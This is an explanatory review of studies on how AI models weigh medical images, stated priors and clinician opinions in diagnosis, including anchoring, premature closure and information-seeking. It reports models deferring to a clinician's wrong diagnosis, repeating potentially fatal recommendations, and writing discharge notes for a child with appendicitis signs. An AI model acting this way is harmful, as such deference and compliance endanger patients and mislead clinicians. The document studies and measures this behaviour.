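Lotfinia and colleagues distinguish three behaviours. The four systems at the top of the table use the image, although they keep 40% to 52% of their correct answers when the label is reversed. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, does not use the image and answers Yes to everything. The text-only systems also do not use the image, since it cannot affect them. Mistral-Small-4-119B is unstable, and its answers sometimes change with the image but do not follow the label.

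When the researchers repeated the audit on 1,380 questions from another hospital's X-rays, every system fell into the same category as before. But the averages combine findings with very different results. The four systems that use the image changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) when the label was reversed. Three of the four changed only 2% to 6% of their answers about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A model can evidently use the image for one finding and give nearly the same answer for another whatever the image shows.

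### Why the new image needs a known label

Removing the image shows how a model answers without the case evidence. Evaluators can instead exchange the image for another of the same kind to test whether the answer follows the evidence, and a missing image then can't cause the model to refuse. If the new image has the opposite label, it supports a new answer while the question still favours the old one, so the evaluator can see which of the two influences the model more.

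Exchanging the X-ray for one with the same label serves the same purpose as a control edit in a written case. Mistral changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label was reversed and 13.6% when it stayed the same. Because these rates are close, its answers apparently changed in response to the new X-ray rather than the finding in question.

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) swapped X-rays between patients at random, without controlling whether the new X-ray had the same label. The older MedGemma-4B changed 30.8% of its answers and MedGemma-27B changed 19.6%. With a blank grey image, the 4B model kept 66.4% of its answers and the 27B model kept 85.0%. The smaller model seems to depend more on the image, but some of its changes after the swap may have been mistakes, since another patient's X-ray often has the same label.

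In the same study, MedGemma-27B gave contradictory answers to 9.4% of questions when the researchers reworded them, compared with 18.2% for the smaller model. An evaluator who tested only rewording would have preferred the larger model, but it may have been more consistent partly because it relied less on the X-ray.

A model that is given a written report can make almost no use of the image. In *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026), MedGemma-27B answered 14 questions about each of 3,199 X-rays, with and without the radiologist's report. The researchers then exchanged the X-ray, usually for another of the same patient. The model changed 20.94% of its answers when it had no report and 4.26% when it had one.

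Relying on the report may be sensible, because a radiologist wrote it and it often states the answer. The few answers that still changed are more revealing because, as with Mistral, changes were not more common when the new X-ray had a different label for the finding. With a slightly different prompt, the model changed 4.30% of its answers when the label was different and 4.81% when it was the same. Even warning the model that the report might be wrong made no clear difference.

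Two X-rays chosen by label can still differ in other ways. They come from different patients and may differ in the angle of view, other diseases or medical devices. A model might identify a collapsed lung from the drain used to treat it, and its SSP would still be high. Lotfinia and colleagues checked one such difference by restricting the analysis to X-rays taken from the same view, and the categories did not change. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reduces the problem by choosing a replacement that looks similar to the original but has a different correct answer.

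Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three vision-language models that use the image then changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of their correct answers. They changed fewer when the black rectangle covered an area of the same size elsewhere, so the marked area mattered. The percentages for the marked area fall between those of two radiologists who took the same test and changed 13.3% and 38.4% of their correct answers. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked area, so keeping the answer is not necessarily a mistake.

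The models' confidence did not help identify the answers that depended on the marked area. Qwen3-VL-32B was on average 82.3% confident in correct answers that changed when the area was hidden and 93.5% confident in those that stayed the same.

### Text-only controls, constant answers and radiologists

Accuracy in the audit did not reliably show whether a system used the X-ray. MedGemma-27B, given only the text, scored 55.3%, higher than two models that received the images. Always answering Yes would have scored 48.0%, and always answering No 52.0%. The text-only score excludes questions the model declined to answer. Counting those as wrong lowers it to 49.8%, below the score for always answering No.

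The mix of correct answers explains much of this. The text-only MedGemma answered Yes to most questions about findings. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B on the questions both answered. Always answering Yes would have scored 100%. On the 1,400 questions where the finding was present in some cases and absent in others, the text-only MedGemma scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% for always answering No.

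*Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage. It averages a system's accuracy on questions whose answer is Yes and its accuracy on those whose answer is No, so any constant answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that require the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B had a balanced accuracy of 63.4% and the text-only MedGemma 53.0%. The three vision-language models that use the image outscored the text-only MedGemma by 4.6 to 10.4 points on shared questions, so they do not use the X-ray very well.

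A comparison with radiologists depends just as much on the mix of questions with the finding present and absent. Two radiologists answered 200 questions, half with the finding present and half with it absent. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Another set of 80 questions contained only X-rays with the finding present. Three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3% on it, and LLaVA-Med, which answers Yes to every question, scored 100%. Claims that a model outperforms radiologists therefore mean little unless the evaluator also reports the scores of a constant answer and a text-only model.

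The radiologists' results help show what a good SSP would be. The SSP is accuracy on present findings plus accuracy on absent ones, minus 100. On the balanced set of 200 questions, this formula gives the radiologists 72 and 64, far above the 22.7 to 41.8 of the systems that use the image. The comparison is approximate because the cases differ and the radiologists saw the X-rays at a higher resolution. Even a perfect reader of X-rays would probably score below 100, because software derived the labels from written reports.

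### Unusual anatomy

Images of rare anatomy provide a natural version of the exchange. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same questions for 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of ordinary anatomy. The questions need almost no medical knowledge. Examples include how many fingers a hand has and which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. Someone who ignored the images and assumed ordinary anatomy would get only the ordinary cases right.

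Twenty-five models averaged 71% accuracy on images of ordinary anatomy and 28% on images of unusual anatomy. GPT-5 scored 79.9% and 43.9%. Three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%, so the unusual images were only slightly harder for them.

Most of the models' errors were answers that would be correct for typical anatomy. The models counted five fingers on 74% of the hands that had more, and two kidneys in 96% of the patients whose kidneys had fused into one. GPT-5 gave the typical answer for 49.1% of the unusual images, and these answers made up nearly nine in ten of its errors on them.

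Ordinary anatomy is both common and typical, so the study cannot separate the influence of base rates from that of the textbook picture. The errors also do not prove that the models gave their prior too much weight. Extra fingers or toes occur in at most about 1 in 800 births. Suppose a model detects an extra finger in 80% of the hands that have one and mistakenly detects one in 1% of the hands that do not. The likelihood ratio is 80, so outside the benchmark, when the model detects a sixth finger, the odds would still be about 10 to 1 that the hand has five. The model would therefore be right to answer five in everyday use, even though that answer would be wrong on a benchmark where half the images are unusual.

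Mayer and colleagues tested the influence of the prior by reversing it. The prompt stated that the image probably showed unusual anatomy, gave the corresponding answer, and told the model to answer differently only if it saw direct evidence. The gap between ordinary and unusual images then reversed for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and shrank for Llama 4 Maverick:

| Model | Unusual anatomy | Ordinary anatomy |
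|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% → 95% | 80% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% → 82% | 81% → 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% → 50% | 67% → 57% |

The gains on unusual images prove little, because the prompt contained the right answer and the model could copy it. The losses on ordinary images are more informative, because there the prompt suggested a wrong answer and GPT-5 accepted it for many images that it had previously read correctly. This suggests that GPT-5 gave too little weight to the images relative to the text, whether the text suggested a right or a wrong answer. The cause could be poor perception, a tendency not to contradict the prompt, or both.

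Longer reasoning helped little. GPT-5 scored 42.9% on unusual anatomy with low reasoning effort, 43.9% with medium and 43.0% with high. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied by no more than about four points, with no steady improvement. Model size also made little difference in the Qwen3-VL family, where accuracy on unusual anatomy was 25.0% at 2 billion parameters and 25.9% at 235 billion. Further reasoning does not help if the model has not detected the sixth finger in the image. These results come mainly from models released in 2025, and newer ones may detect more.

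The researchers also turned 70 of the images into questions about treatment, and the gap reversed for all three models. One question showed a pregnancy ultrasound and asked whether the hospital needed one newborn resuscitation team or more. GPT-5 was right on 88.6% of the images with unusual anatomy and 22.9% of those with ordinary anatomy. The high score on unusual anatomy is weak evidence that GPT-5 recognized rare conditions, because the cautious option was correct for unusual anatomy and wrong for ordinary anatomy. Always choosing that option would score 100% and 0%, an average of 50%, and GPT-5 averaged 56%.

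## Experiments that vary the prior while the evidence stays fixed

Mayer and colleagues used a prompt that reversed the expected anatomy but also gave the model an answer to copy. A cleaner test changes only the stated prior. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* describes a suitable case, in which a patient has a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. The prior probability of a fracture is 5%, and the CT scan is positive. Such scans detect 85% of fractures and wrongly flag 25% of intact bones, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 3.4 and raises the probability to about 15%. If the evaluator changes only the prior, to 50%, the answer should be 77%.

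The answer should shift by as much as the prior in log odds, because the scan contributes the same amount both times. Raising the prior from 5% to 50% increases its log odds by 2.9. If a model answers 15% with the first prior and 40% with the second, the log odds of its answer increase by 1.3, so its prior weight, w_p, is 1.3/2.9, or about 0.45.

The evaluator then keeps the prior at 5% and changes the scan from positive to negative, which lowers the correct answer from 15% to 1%. Whatever prior the model uses cancels out, so the size of the fall gives the evidence weight, w_e. Both tests require the model to report probabilities, not just choices.

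The reverse test also requires evidence of known strength. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far 16 pieces of evidence moved models' log odds, regardless of each model's starting odds. On average, the odds of the true answer rose by a factor of about 2.7 for a Qwen3 model and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. We can't tell which model weighed the evidence better without knowing how strong it was.

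### Repeated risk estimates in intensive care

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) ran both tests on real patient records. They selected 1,000 intensive-care patients who later needed a ventilator with a breathing tube, and 1,000 patients of similar age and the same sex who did not. The model read each patient's record up to four times during the first day and estimated the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. After the first reading, it could also see its previous estimate.

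To isolate the effect of the previous estimate, the researchers replaced it with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and left the current record unchanged. The new estimate was on average 26.2 points higher when the supplied figure was 90% than when it was 10%. When they repeated the test with another 2,000 intensive-care stays, asking about the need for vasopressors (drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure), the difference was 24.5 points.

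The reverse test kept the previous estimate the same and supplied new breathing measurements. The table shows how much each measurement changed and the average effect on the estimated risk, in percentage points.

| Size of change | Breaths per minute | Blood oxygen saturation | Oxygen supplied per minute | Effect of worsening | Effect of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 litre | +16.4 | −11.7 |
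| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 litres | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 litres | +45.2 | −25.6 |

In one control, the prompt said that no new measurements were available, and the estimates did not change. In the other, the prompt repeated the old measurements, and 97% of the estimates stayed the same. The model was therefore responding to the measurements and not just to additional text.

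Zeng and Zhang conclude that the model responds more strongly to deterioration than to recovery. A risk estimate of 30% has more room to rise than to fall, but the difference remained for moderate and strong changes after they corrected for this. However, the improvements may have been weaker evidence than the deteriorations, because the researchers kept all values within physiological limits. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 96% can lose seven points but gain only four. These limits restrict large improvements more than small ones, which may partly explain why the difference grew with the size of the change.

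Prompting did not solve the problem. One prompt told the model to assess the current record before considering its previous estimate, and another warned that the previous estimate might be wrong or outdated. Each reduced the pull of the previous estimate by less than 1.5 points. Neither made the predictions more accurate, and the warning increased the average error by 0.4 points.

The researchers also tried a rule that used the previous estimate only when changes in the patient's breathing measurements supported its effect. A fairly strict version used the previous estimate in 5.6% of predictions, and the average error was still no lower than when the model was never given it.

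### How much an earlier estimate should count

Bayes' rule can require a shift larger than 26 points, so a shift of that size isn't necessarily evidence of bias. If the supplied figures were genuine priors, based on information missing from the record, the model's posterior odds should be 81 times as high with a prior of 90% as with a prior of 10%. If the record also contained no relevant evidence, the model's answers should be 80 points apart.

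The average shift does not determine w_p either, because a percentage point is a larger change in log odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A 26-point rise from 37% to 63% implies a w_p of about 0.24, while the same rise from 1% to 27% implies about 0.82.

But the previous estimate was not a genuine prior in this sense, because the current record covered nearly everything the model could have based it on. The record summarized the last 24 hours, and no patient had been in intensive care for longer than that. Counting both the estimate and the record would count the same measurements twice. A model's own earlier estimate therefore deserves almost no weight here, though an estimate from a doctor who had examined the patient would deserve more.

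The proper weight for a stated probability can also depend on what has happened since it was given. *Same Answer, Different Future* points out that observations that contradict the probability also make its source less likely to have been right. A model could reasonably accept an estimate of 10% for a stable patient and discard the same estimate for a patient who is getting worse.

A supplied estimate concerns one patient rather than a population, so it is not a base rate either. The 26-point shift therefore resembles anchoring in physicians more than a preference for common diagnoses. A model could rely heavily on its last estimate and still ignore how many intensive-care patients need a ventilator.

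The controlled tests used only one small model, Qwen3-8B, which performed poorly. Its AUROC was 0.545, which means that about 54.5% of the time it gave a higher risk estimate to a record followed by ventilation than to one that wasn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. A model that can barely judge risk from the record may rely on whatever number it is given, and a more capable model might do so less.

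Seven other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were tested in a simpler comparison, with and without their own real earlier estimates. Including the earlier estimate increased the average error of all eight models, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The harm is therefore not limited to Qwen3-8B, although this comparison cannot show how much weight each model gave the estimate.

### Base rates stated in the prompt

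Experiments with balls and cages avoid these problems because they specify both the prior and the strength of the evidence. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) gave several older OpenAI models a task that economists had designed for people. A die roll with known odds selects one of two cages, and six balls drawn from that cage are the evidence. The task is to identify which cage was more likely used.

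GPT-3.5 often left the prior out of its written reasoning, and its choices matched Bayes' rule only 59% of the time, compared with 82% for people. GPT-4 reached 78% and GPT-4o 86%. GPT-4o gave the prior and the balls almost equal weight. GPT-4 gave the prior more weight than the balls when it chose a cage, but less when it reported a probability, so weights estimated from a model's probabilities may not describe its choices.

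GPT-4 also solved the numerical problem from Morgan and colleagues' survey, in which practitioners put the probability of disease at 95%. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the problem 100 times, and its median answer was the correct 2%. This is a standard textbook problem, so GPT-4 may have recognized the type of question and applied the formula.

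Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the effect of stated base rates without asking models for a calculation. Six models judged whether German texts were by people or by AI, and the prompt stated that AI had written either 20% or 80% of them. The texts stayed the same, so by Bayes' rule the odds of "AI" should be 16 times as high when the stated share is 80% rather than 20%. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant.

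Before post-training, all six models gave the base rate too little weight, with a w_p between 0.06 and 0.51. Afterwards, five of them gave it too much, with a w_p between 1.3 and 3.9. At the upper end, the odds rose by a factor of about 56,000 when they should have risen by a factor of 16. The sixth stayed at 0.44.

These weights depend partly on the prompt's wording. When the prompt named the share of human texts first, the shift in one post-trained model, Gemma 3 4B, fell by almost half. The post-trained models also gave more extreme log odds in general, including when they distinguished one text from another. If post-training doubled both w_p and w_e, the probabilities would become exaggerated but the models would make the same choices. Laubrock therefore also compared the shift with the spread of each model's answers across texts. By this measure, the base rate still gained influence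 in five models, but by less, and in one of them the gain disappeared with the other wording.

*CogBias* groups base-rate neglect with anchoring and two other biases. Together, the four biases shifted three models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points. Prompts meant to counter these biases reduced accuracy by about four points. The published figures cover the whole group, so they do not show either effect for base-rate neglect alone.

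### How a model can neglect one base rate and rely on another

Most experiments on base-rate neglect resemble algebra word problems, according to *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*. They supply the prior and the likelihood ratio, and the participant has to combine them. In a clinic, a doctor usually has to know from experience how common a disease is. A language model also has a learned prior, which may influence its answer even when the prompt states a different one.

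Suppose a model has learned that disease A is ten times as common as disease B, but the prompt states that they are equally common in this clinic. The patient has a finding that is five times as probable under B. The right answer is B, with a probability of 83%. A model that ignores the stated base rate starts from odds of 10 to 1 for A, gives B a 33% chance and answers A. If the prompt instead states that B is ten times as common as A, the correct probability of B rises to 98%, but the model still gives B a 33% chance.

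An evaluator who varies the stated rate would find a w_p of 0 and conclude that the model neglects base rates. Another who reads its diagnoses would find that it keeps naming the common disease. Both would be right, because the prior in the formula has two sources, each with its own weight:

log prior odds used = w_s × stated log odds + w_l × learned log odds

When the stated rate is reliable and describes the patient's population, w_s should be 1 and w_l should be 0. Changing the number in the prompt measures only w_s. To measure how much the learned prior matters, the evaluator can state the same rate for several pairs of diseases, choose findings of equal strength, and check whether the model still favors the disease it learned is more common.

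Rodman and colleagues' other results show that a model can perform very differently without stated numbers. GPT-4 put the probability of poor blood supply to the heart at 3% before an exercise test, within the range that research supports. After a positive result, its estimate was 69%, which was much too high and almost the same as the practitioners' 70%. GPT-4's medians imply a likelihood ratio of about 72 instead of 2 to 2.7, so it gave the test result far too much weight, with a w_e of roughly 4 to 6.

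In another case, GPT-4's estimate was already wrong before the test. The question referred to a urinary tract infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine and no symptoms. GPT-4 put the probability of infection at 26% before a urine culture, when it should have been at most 1%, and at 90% after a positive one. Rodman and colleagues suggest that the model had accepted the label in the question.

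A description of the setting can change a model's prior without stating a number. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the history and imaging findings for 322 published radiology quiz cases and asked for three possible diagnoses. With no setting, the list included the correct diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. The figure rose to 70.2% when the prompt said that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases were more likely, and fell to 59.9% when it described a primary care clinic. In one case, Claude correctly named a glomus tumour of the breast, which is rare, when the prompt gave no setting. When the prompt described primary care, it listed angiolipoma, fibroadenoma and breast cancer instead.

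The primary care prompt falsely described the quiz cases as coming from a setting where common diseases are more likely, so the lower score does not show that Claude reasoned badly. The prompts also gave the model different roles, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. Because the prompts did not state base rates, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but cannot give a value for w_p.

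An evaluator can ask the model for its own base rate instead of stating one. Vitali and Banaji did this when they compared two models with 294 people. They asked how likely it was that the man, rather than the woman, was the doctor, and asked again after saying which of them had performed surgery. They also asked what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. They compared the second answer with the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the other answers.

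The order of the questions affected the answers, especially the models' answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first asked to estimate how often nurses perform surgery, it then gave a 100% probability that the person who had operated was the doctor in all 210 sessions. When it was asked for that estimate last, the median probability it gave for the doctor was 95%. Bayes' rule requires an answer of 100% if nurses never operate, so asking for the estimate first seems to have made the model more consistent with its own figures. Asking a model about its beliefs can therefore change how it uses them.

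Both models, like people, also condemned a hypothetical person for making the same kind of judgement from base rates. Asking a model whether base rates should count is therefore a poor way to find out whether it uses them.

### When a clinician gives an opinion first

Doctors who consult a model often mention a diagnosis they suspect. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this affects the model's answers, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 variants of eight models, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, and then again after reading a clinician's list and recommendations. The models were instructed to do their own analysis. The clinician's list was either an expert's, which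 always included the right diagnosis, or a misleading one, which always omitted it.

After reading the expert's reasoning, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 points more often on average. This gain overstates how much their own reasoning improved, because they could include the right answer just by copying the expert's list. After reading the misleading reasoning, they included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning effort did not drop at all.

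Some loss of accuracy is reasonable, because a clinician's opinion is also evidence. Suppose doctors' lists include the right diagnosis in 80% of cases and any particular wrong one in 20%. When a list omits a diagnosis, the odds of that diagnosis should fall by a factor of four. The misleading lists omitted the right diagnosis every time, so even a model that weighted doctors' opinions correctly would have done worse with them.

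The misleading clinicians also recommended unsuitable next steps. Of the recommendations that reviewers considered potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs. The average across all the models was 32%, and it fell to 5% when the researchers kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This filter kept 73% of the experts' helpful recommendations.

In another test, a clinician argued for a particular diagnosis after the model had chosen one. The table shows how often models switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and from the right one to a plausible wrong one.

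| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to almost any argument. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely accepted a wrong diagnosis, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. Testing only misleading arguments would have made this resistance to changing its diagnosis look like good judgement. The two columns cover different cases, because a model's first diagnosis is wrong more often on hard cases, so the gap between the columns only roughly measures how well the model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones.

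The clinician's supporting reasons had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted the wrong diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 17% when the clinician only asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 43% and 74%. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, though they did not test this.

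Prompting worked better here than in the intensive-care study. When the clinician's message began by admitting uncertainty, GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash again included the right diagnosis about as often as they had on their own, or slightly more. They also still benefited from the expert's reasoning. One possible reason is that these models could fall back on their own answers, which had included the right diagnosis in 70% to 77% of cases, whereas Qwen3-8B could hardly predict who would need a ventilator.

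## Tests and work records that show a model stopping too early

In most of the experiments so far, the model received all the evidence it needed and could go wrong only by misusing it. A model can also answer before it has that evidence, as doctors do in premature closure. Evaluators test for this by withholding information the answer depends on, or by letting the model ask for information and recording its requests.

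### Exam questions without a right answer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA. MedQA is based on the American medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half of the questions in each set and mixed these with the intact ones. Every prompt allowed the models to abstain, which was the right response when the correct option was missing.

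On the altered MedQA questions, the models chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. Handler and colleagues then added a safety prompt telling them to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The average rate of wrong choices fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Grok 3 improved most but lost more accuracy on the intact questions than the other four models, which lost about one point on average.

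Choosing an option after the correct one has been removed does not necessarily mean that the model relied on a base rate. Many exam questions ask which of the listed diagnoses is most likely, and one of the remaining diagnoses may still be more likely than the others. Suppose a model weighs the findings properly and gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 80% and the other four 12%, 5%, 2% and 1%. If the correct diagnosis is removed and the model takes the question literally, it will choose the 12% diagnosis.

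The effect of the safety prompt partly supports this explanation. The prompt added no medical information, yet it eliminated nearly a third of the wrong choices, so many of those choices must have depended on how the models understood the task. But the models still answered almost half of the altered questions when explicitly told to abstain, and a tendency to follow the format explains those answers less well.

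An evaluator testing for reliance on base rates could keep, among the wrong options, a common disease that the findings contradict and a rare disease that they partly fit. A model that keeps choosing the common disease is probably relying on its prior. The prompts in this study also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1, which could help show whether a model rates its choice as convincing or only as the best of several poor options.

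### Patients who leave out details

The same researchers took 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria. In 361 of them, the conversation lacked context a doctor would need. Physicians had marked 180 of these as potentially urgent and 181 as low-risk.

The models answered the low-risk questions too soon 81% of the time on average (range 73% to 96%) and the urgent questions too soon 19% of the time (range 5% to 36%). Handler and colleagues conclude that the models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing context when a case seems harmless.

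However, the two groups of questions had different grading criteria. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without asking for more information. It failed an urgent question if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that sent everyone to hospital and never asked a question would therefore pass every urgent case and fail every low-risk one. The results show that the models often recognize emergencies, but they don't show that the models notice missing context more often in emergencies.

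The low-risk criterion also differs from premature closure in the usual sense. When one patient described recurrent hand tremors and little else, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice. That response scored only 0.08, even though it listed many causes rather than settling on one diagnosis. The basic prompt had also told the model to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage it to reply with a question.

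The table shows how often each model answered when it should not have, with and without a safety prompt. The last column covers 191 requests that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers.

| Model | Altered MedQA questions | HealthBench questions | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
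| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The HealthBench rates look low partly because 250 of the 861 questions gave enough context for a direct answer to count as correct. Excluding those questions would raise the average before the safety prompt from 30% to about 42%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on HealthBench, but it also judged the open answers, including its own. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7 (kappa 0.69).

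The adversarial requests reveal little about diagnosis from base rates, because the models recognized what the evidence meant and complied anyway. One request was to write notes for sending a five-year-old home with antibiotics, though the child had a fever and the classic signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

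### Lists of possible diagnoses

A doctor with little information should keep several diagnoses in mind. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Rao and colleagues tested whether 21 models could do this, using 29 published cases. They revealed each case in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms and later adding the physical examination and laboratory results. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the announcement of the study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. But every model failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

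The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as an appropriate list, which the announcement does not define. Suppose a list should contain eight diagnoses and a model includes each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. The model would fail 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸) if a single omission fails the whole list, but would score 80% on average if each diagnosis earns partial credit.

Judging by the models' overall scores, the lists seem to have earned partial credit elsewhere in the study. The researchers combined four stages (listing diagnoses, choosing tests, making the final diagnosis and managing treatment) into one score designed to expose uneven performance. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored highest, at 78%. If the stages count equally, a model that scored less than 20% for its lists would average less than 80% even with perfect scores on the other three. A score of 78% is therefore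 hard to explain unless the lists earned considerably more than 20%. The failure rate of over 80% probably reflects a strict rule that counts a partly correct list as a failure.

The study also could not show what happens when a model stops too early, because the researchers supplied the next findings no matter what the model had listed. Even a model with a poor list received the results that pointed to the right diagnosis.

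### What models request before they diagnose

A model can have high final accuracy without investigating. In the earlier example, disease A is ten times as common as disease B, so 1,100 patients might include 1,000 with A and 100 with B. Suppose an examination reveals the decisive finding in 60 of the patients with B and 20 of those with A, which makes it 30 times as probable under B. A model that examines nobody and always answers A is right 91% of the time. A model that examines everyone and uses the result properly is right 95% of the time. The accuracies are close, even though the first model misses every patient with B and the second identifies 60 of them. A record of which examinations each model requested would distinguish the two models even on a patient who has A.

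*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) records how 32 models worked through 20 difficult cases, mostly of blood cancer. A haematologist wrote the cases for the study, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit through the hospital work-up to the final genetic and molecular results. In each round, a model requested one piece of information at a time until it decided to give its diagnosis and treatment plan.

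One patient was a 78-year-old man with fever, cough, breathlessness, growing fatigue and a poor appetite. He was in septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and his leukaemia had returned. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any tests. A blood count would have shown leukaemia cells and a severe shortage of normal blood cells. Twenty-two models recognized acute leukaemia in that round.

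Kimi's diagnosis was correct but incomplete, and its emergency treatment was appropriate. In an ordinary emergency department, few patients with pneumonia and septic shock also have leukaemia, so the answer agrees with the base rate. But according to the instructions, the cases came from haematology, which should have raised the model's prior for a blood disease. Kimi also included a blood count in its treatment plan but gave its diagnosis before it had the result.

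GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, relied on the usual case more openly. It was given the case of a 32-year-old woman with a lymphoma. Some lymphomas of this kind have rearrangements in two genes, MYC and BCL2, and need more intensive treatment. The model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to request a genetic test for these rearrangements. It then wrote that "we can assume it's classic DLBCL not double hit", meaning the ordinary form of the disease, and chose the standard treatment without requesting the test, which would have shown both rearrangements.

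On average, the models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where they made fewer than two requests per case. Models that obtained more information were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. But models that reason better may also request more, so the correlation does not prove that more requests would have improved the diagnoses. A low share is also not always a fault, because the measure gives unnecessary and decisive tests equal weight.

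Braitsch and colleagues also infer anchoring because the models often failed to recover from early mistakes. Of the diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 66% were still wrong or only partly right in the third. But each round required a more specific answer, so a model that moved from the wrong disease to the right one still counted as not having recovered if it missed the exact subtype. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%.

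The models' written reasoning showed few signs of these problems. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, graded 1,008 reasoning traces, and 91% met a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. It found specific errors, including premature closure, in only 8.8%. The error list deliberately excluded incomplete work-ups and missed findings, which the study measured in other ways. A model can also reason well about the facts it has collected even when it has collected too few.

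### Measuring the evidence a diagnosis requires

A better measure would count only the evidence needed to establish the diagnosis. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for *root-cause analysis*, which traces a computer failure to the component and fault that caused it. The researchers produced 754 failures in two running demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service, each made up of many small programs that call one another. They confirmed that each fault had the intended effect and stored the responses of 12 diagnostic tools. An agent, here a language model that can use the tools, starts with a description of the symptom and chooses what to inspect. Every agent that makes the same query gets the same response.

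For each failure, annotators listed the facts that together establish the cause, and every tool response that reveals each fact. In one case, the shop's currency service failed because its selector, the rule that decides which running programs receive its traffic, required a label that those programs lacked. The agent has to find that the service has no working destination (M1). It also has to compare the selector with the labels, either by looking up the selector (M2) and the labels (M3) separately or by opening a configuration file that shows both (M4). The requirement is therefore:

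M1 and [M4 or (M2 and M3)]

An agent that establishes only M1 and M2 has seen the symptom and half of the mismatch. It gets partial credit of 0.75, the average of 1 for the symptom and 0.5 for the mismatch. But it does not achieve *evidence closure*, which requires the whole formula to be true. Extra queries do not reduce either score, so an agent does not have to follow a particular expert's route.

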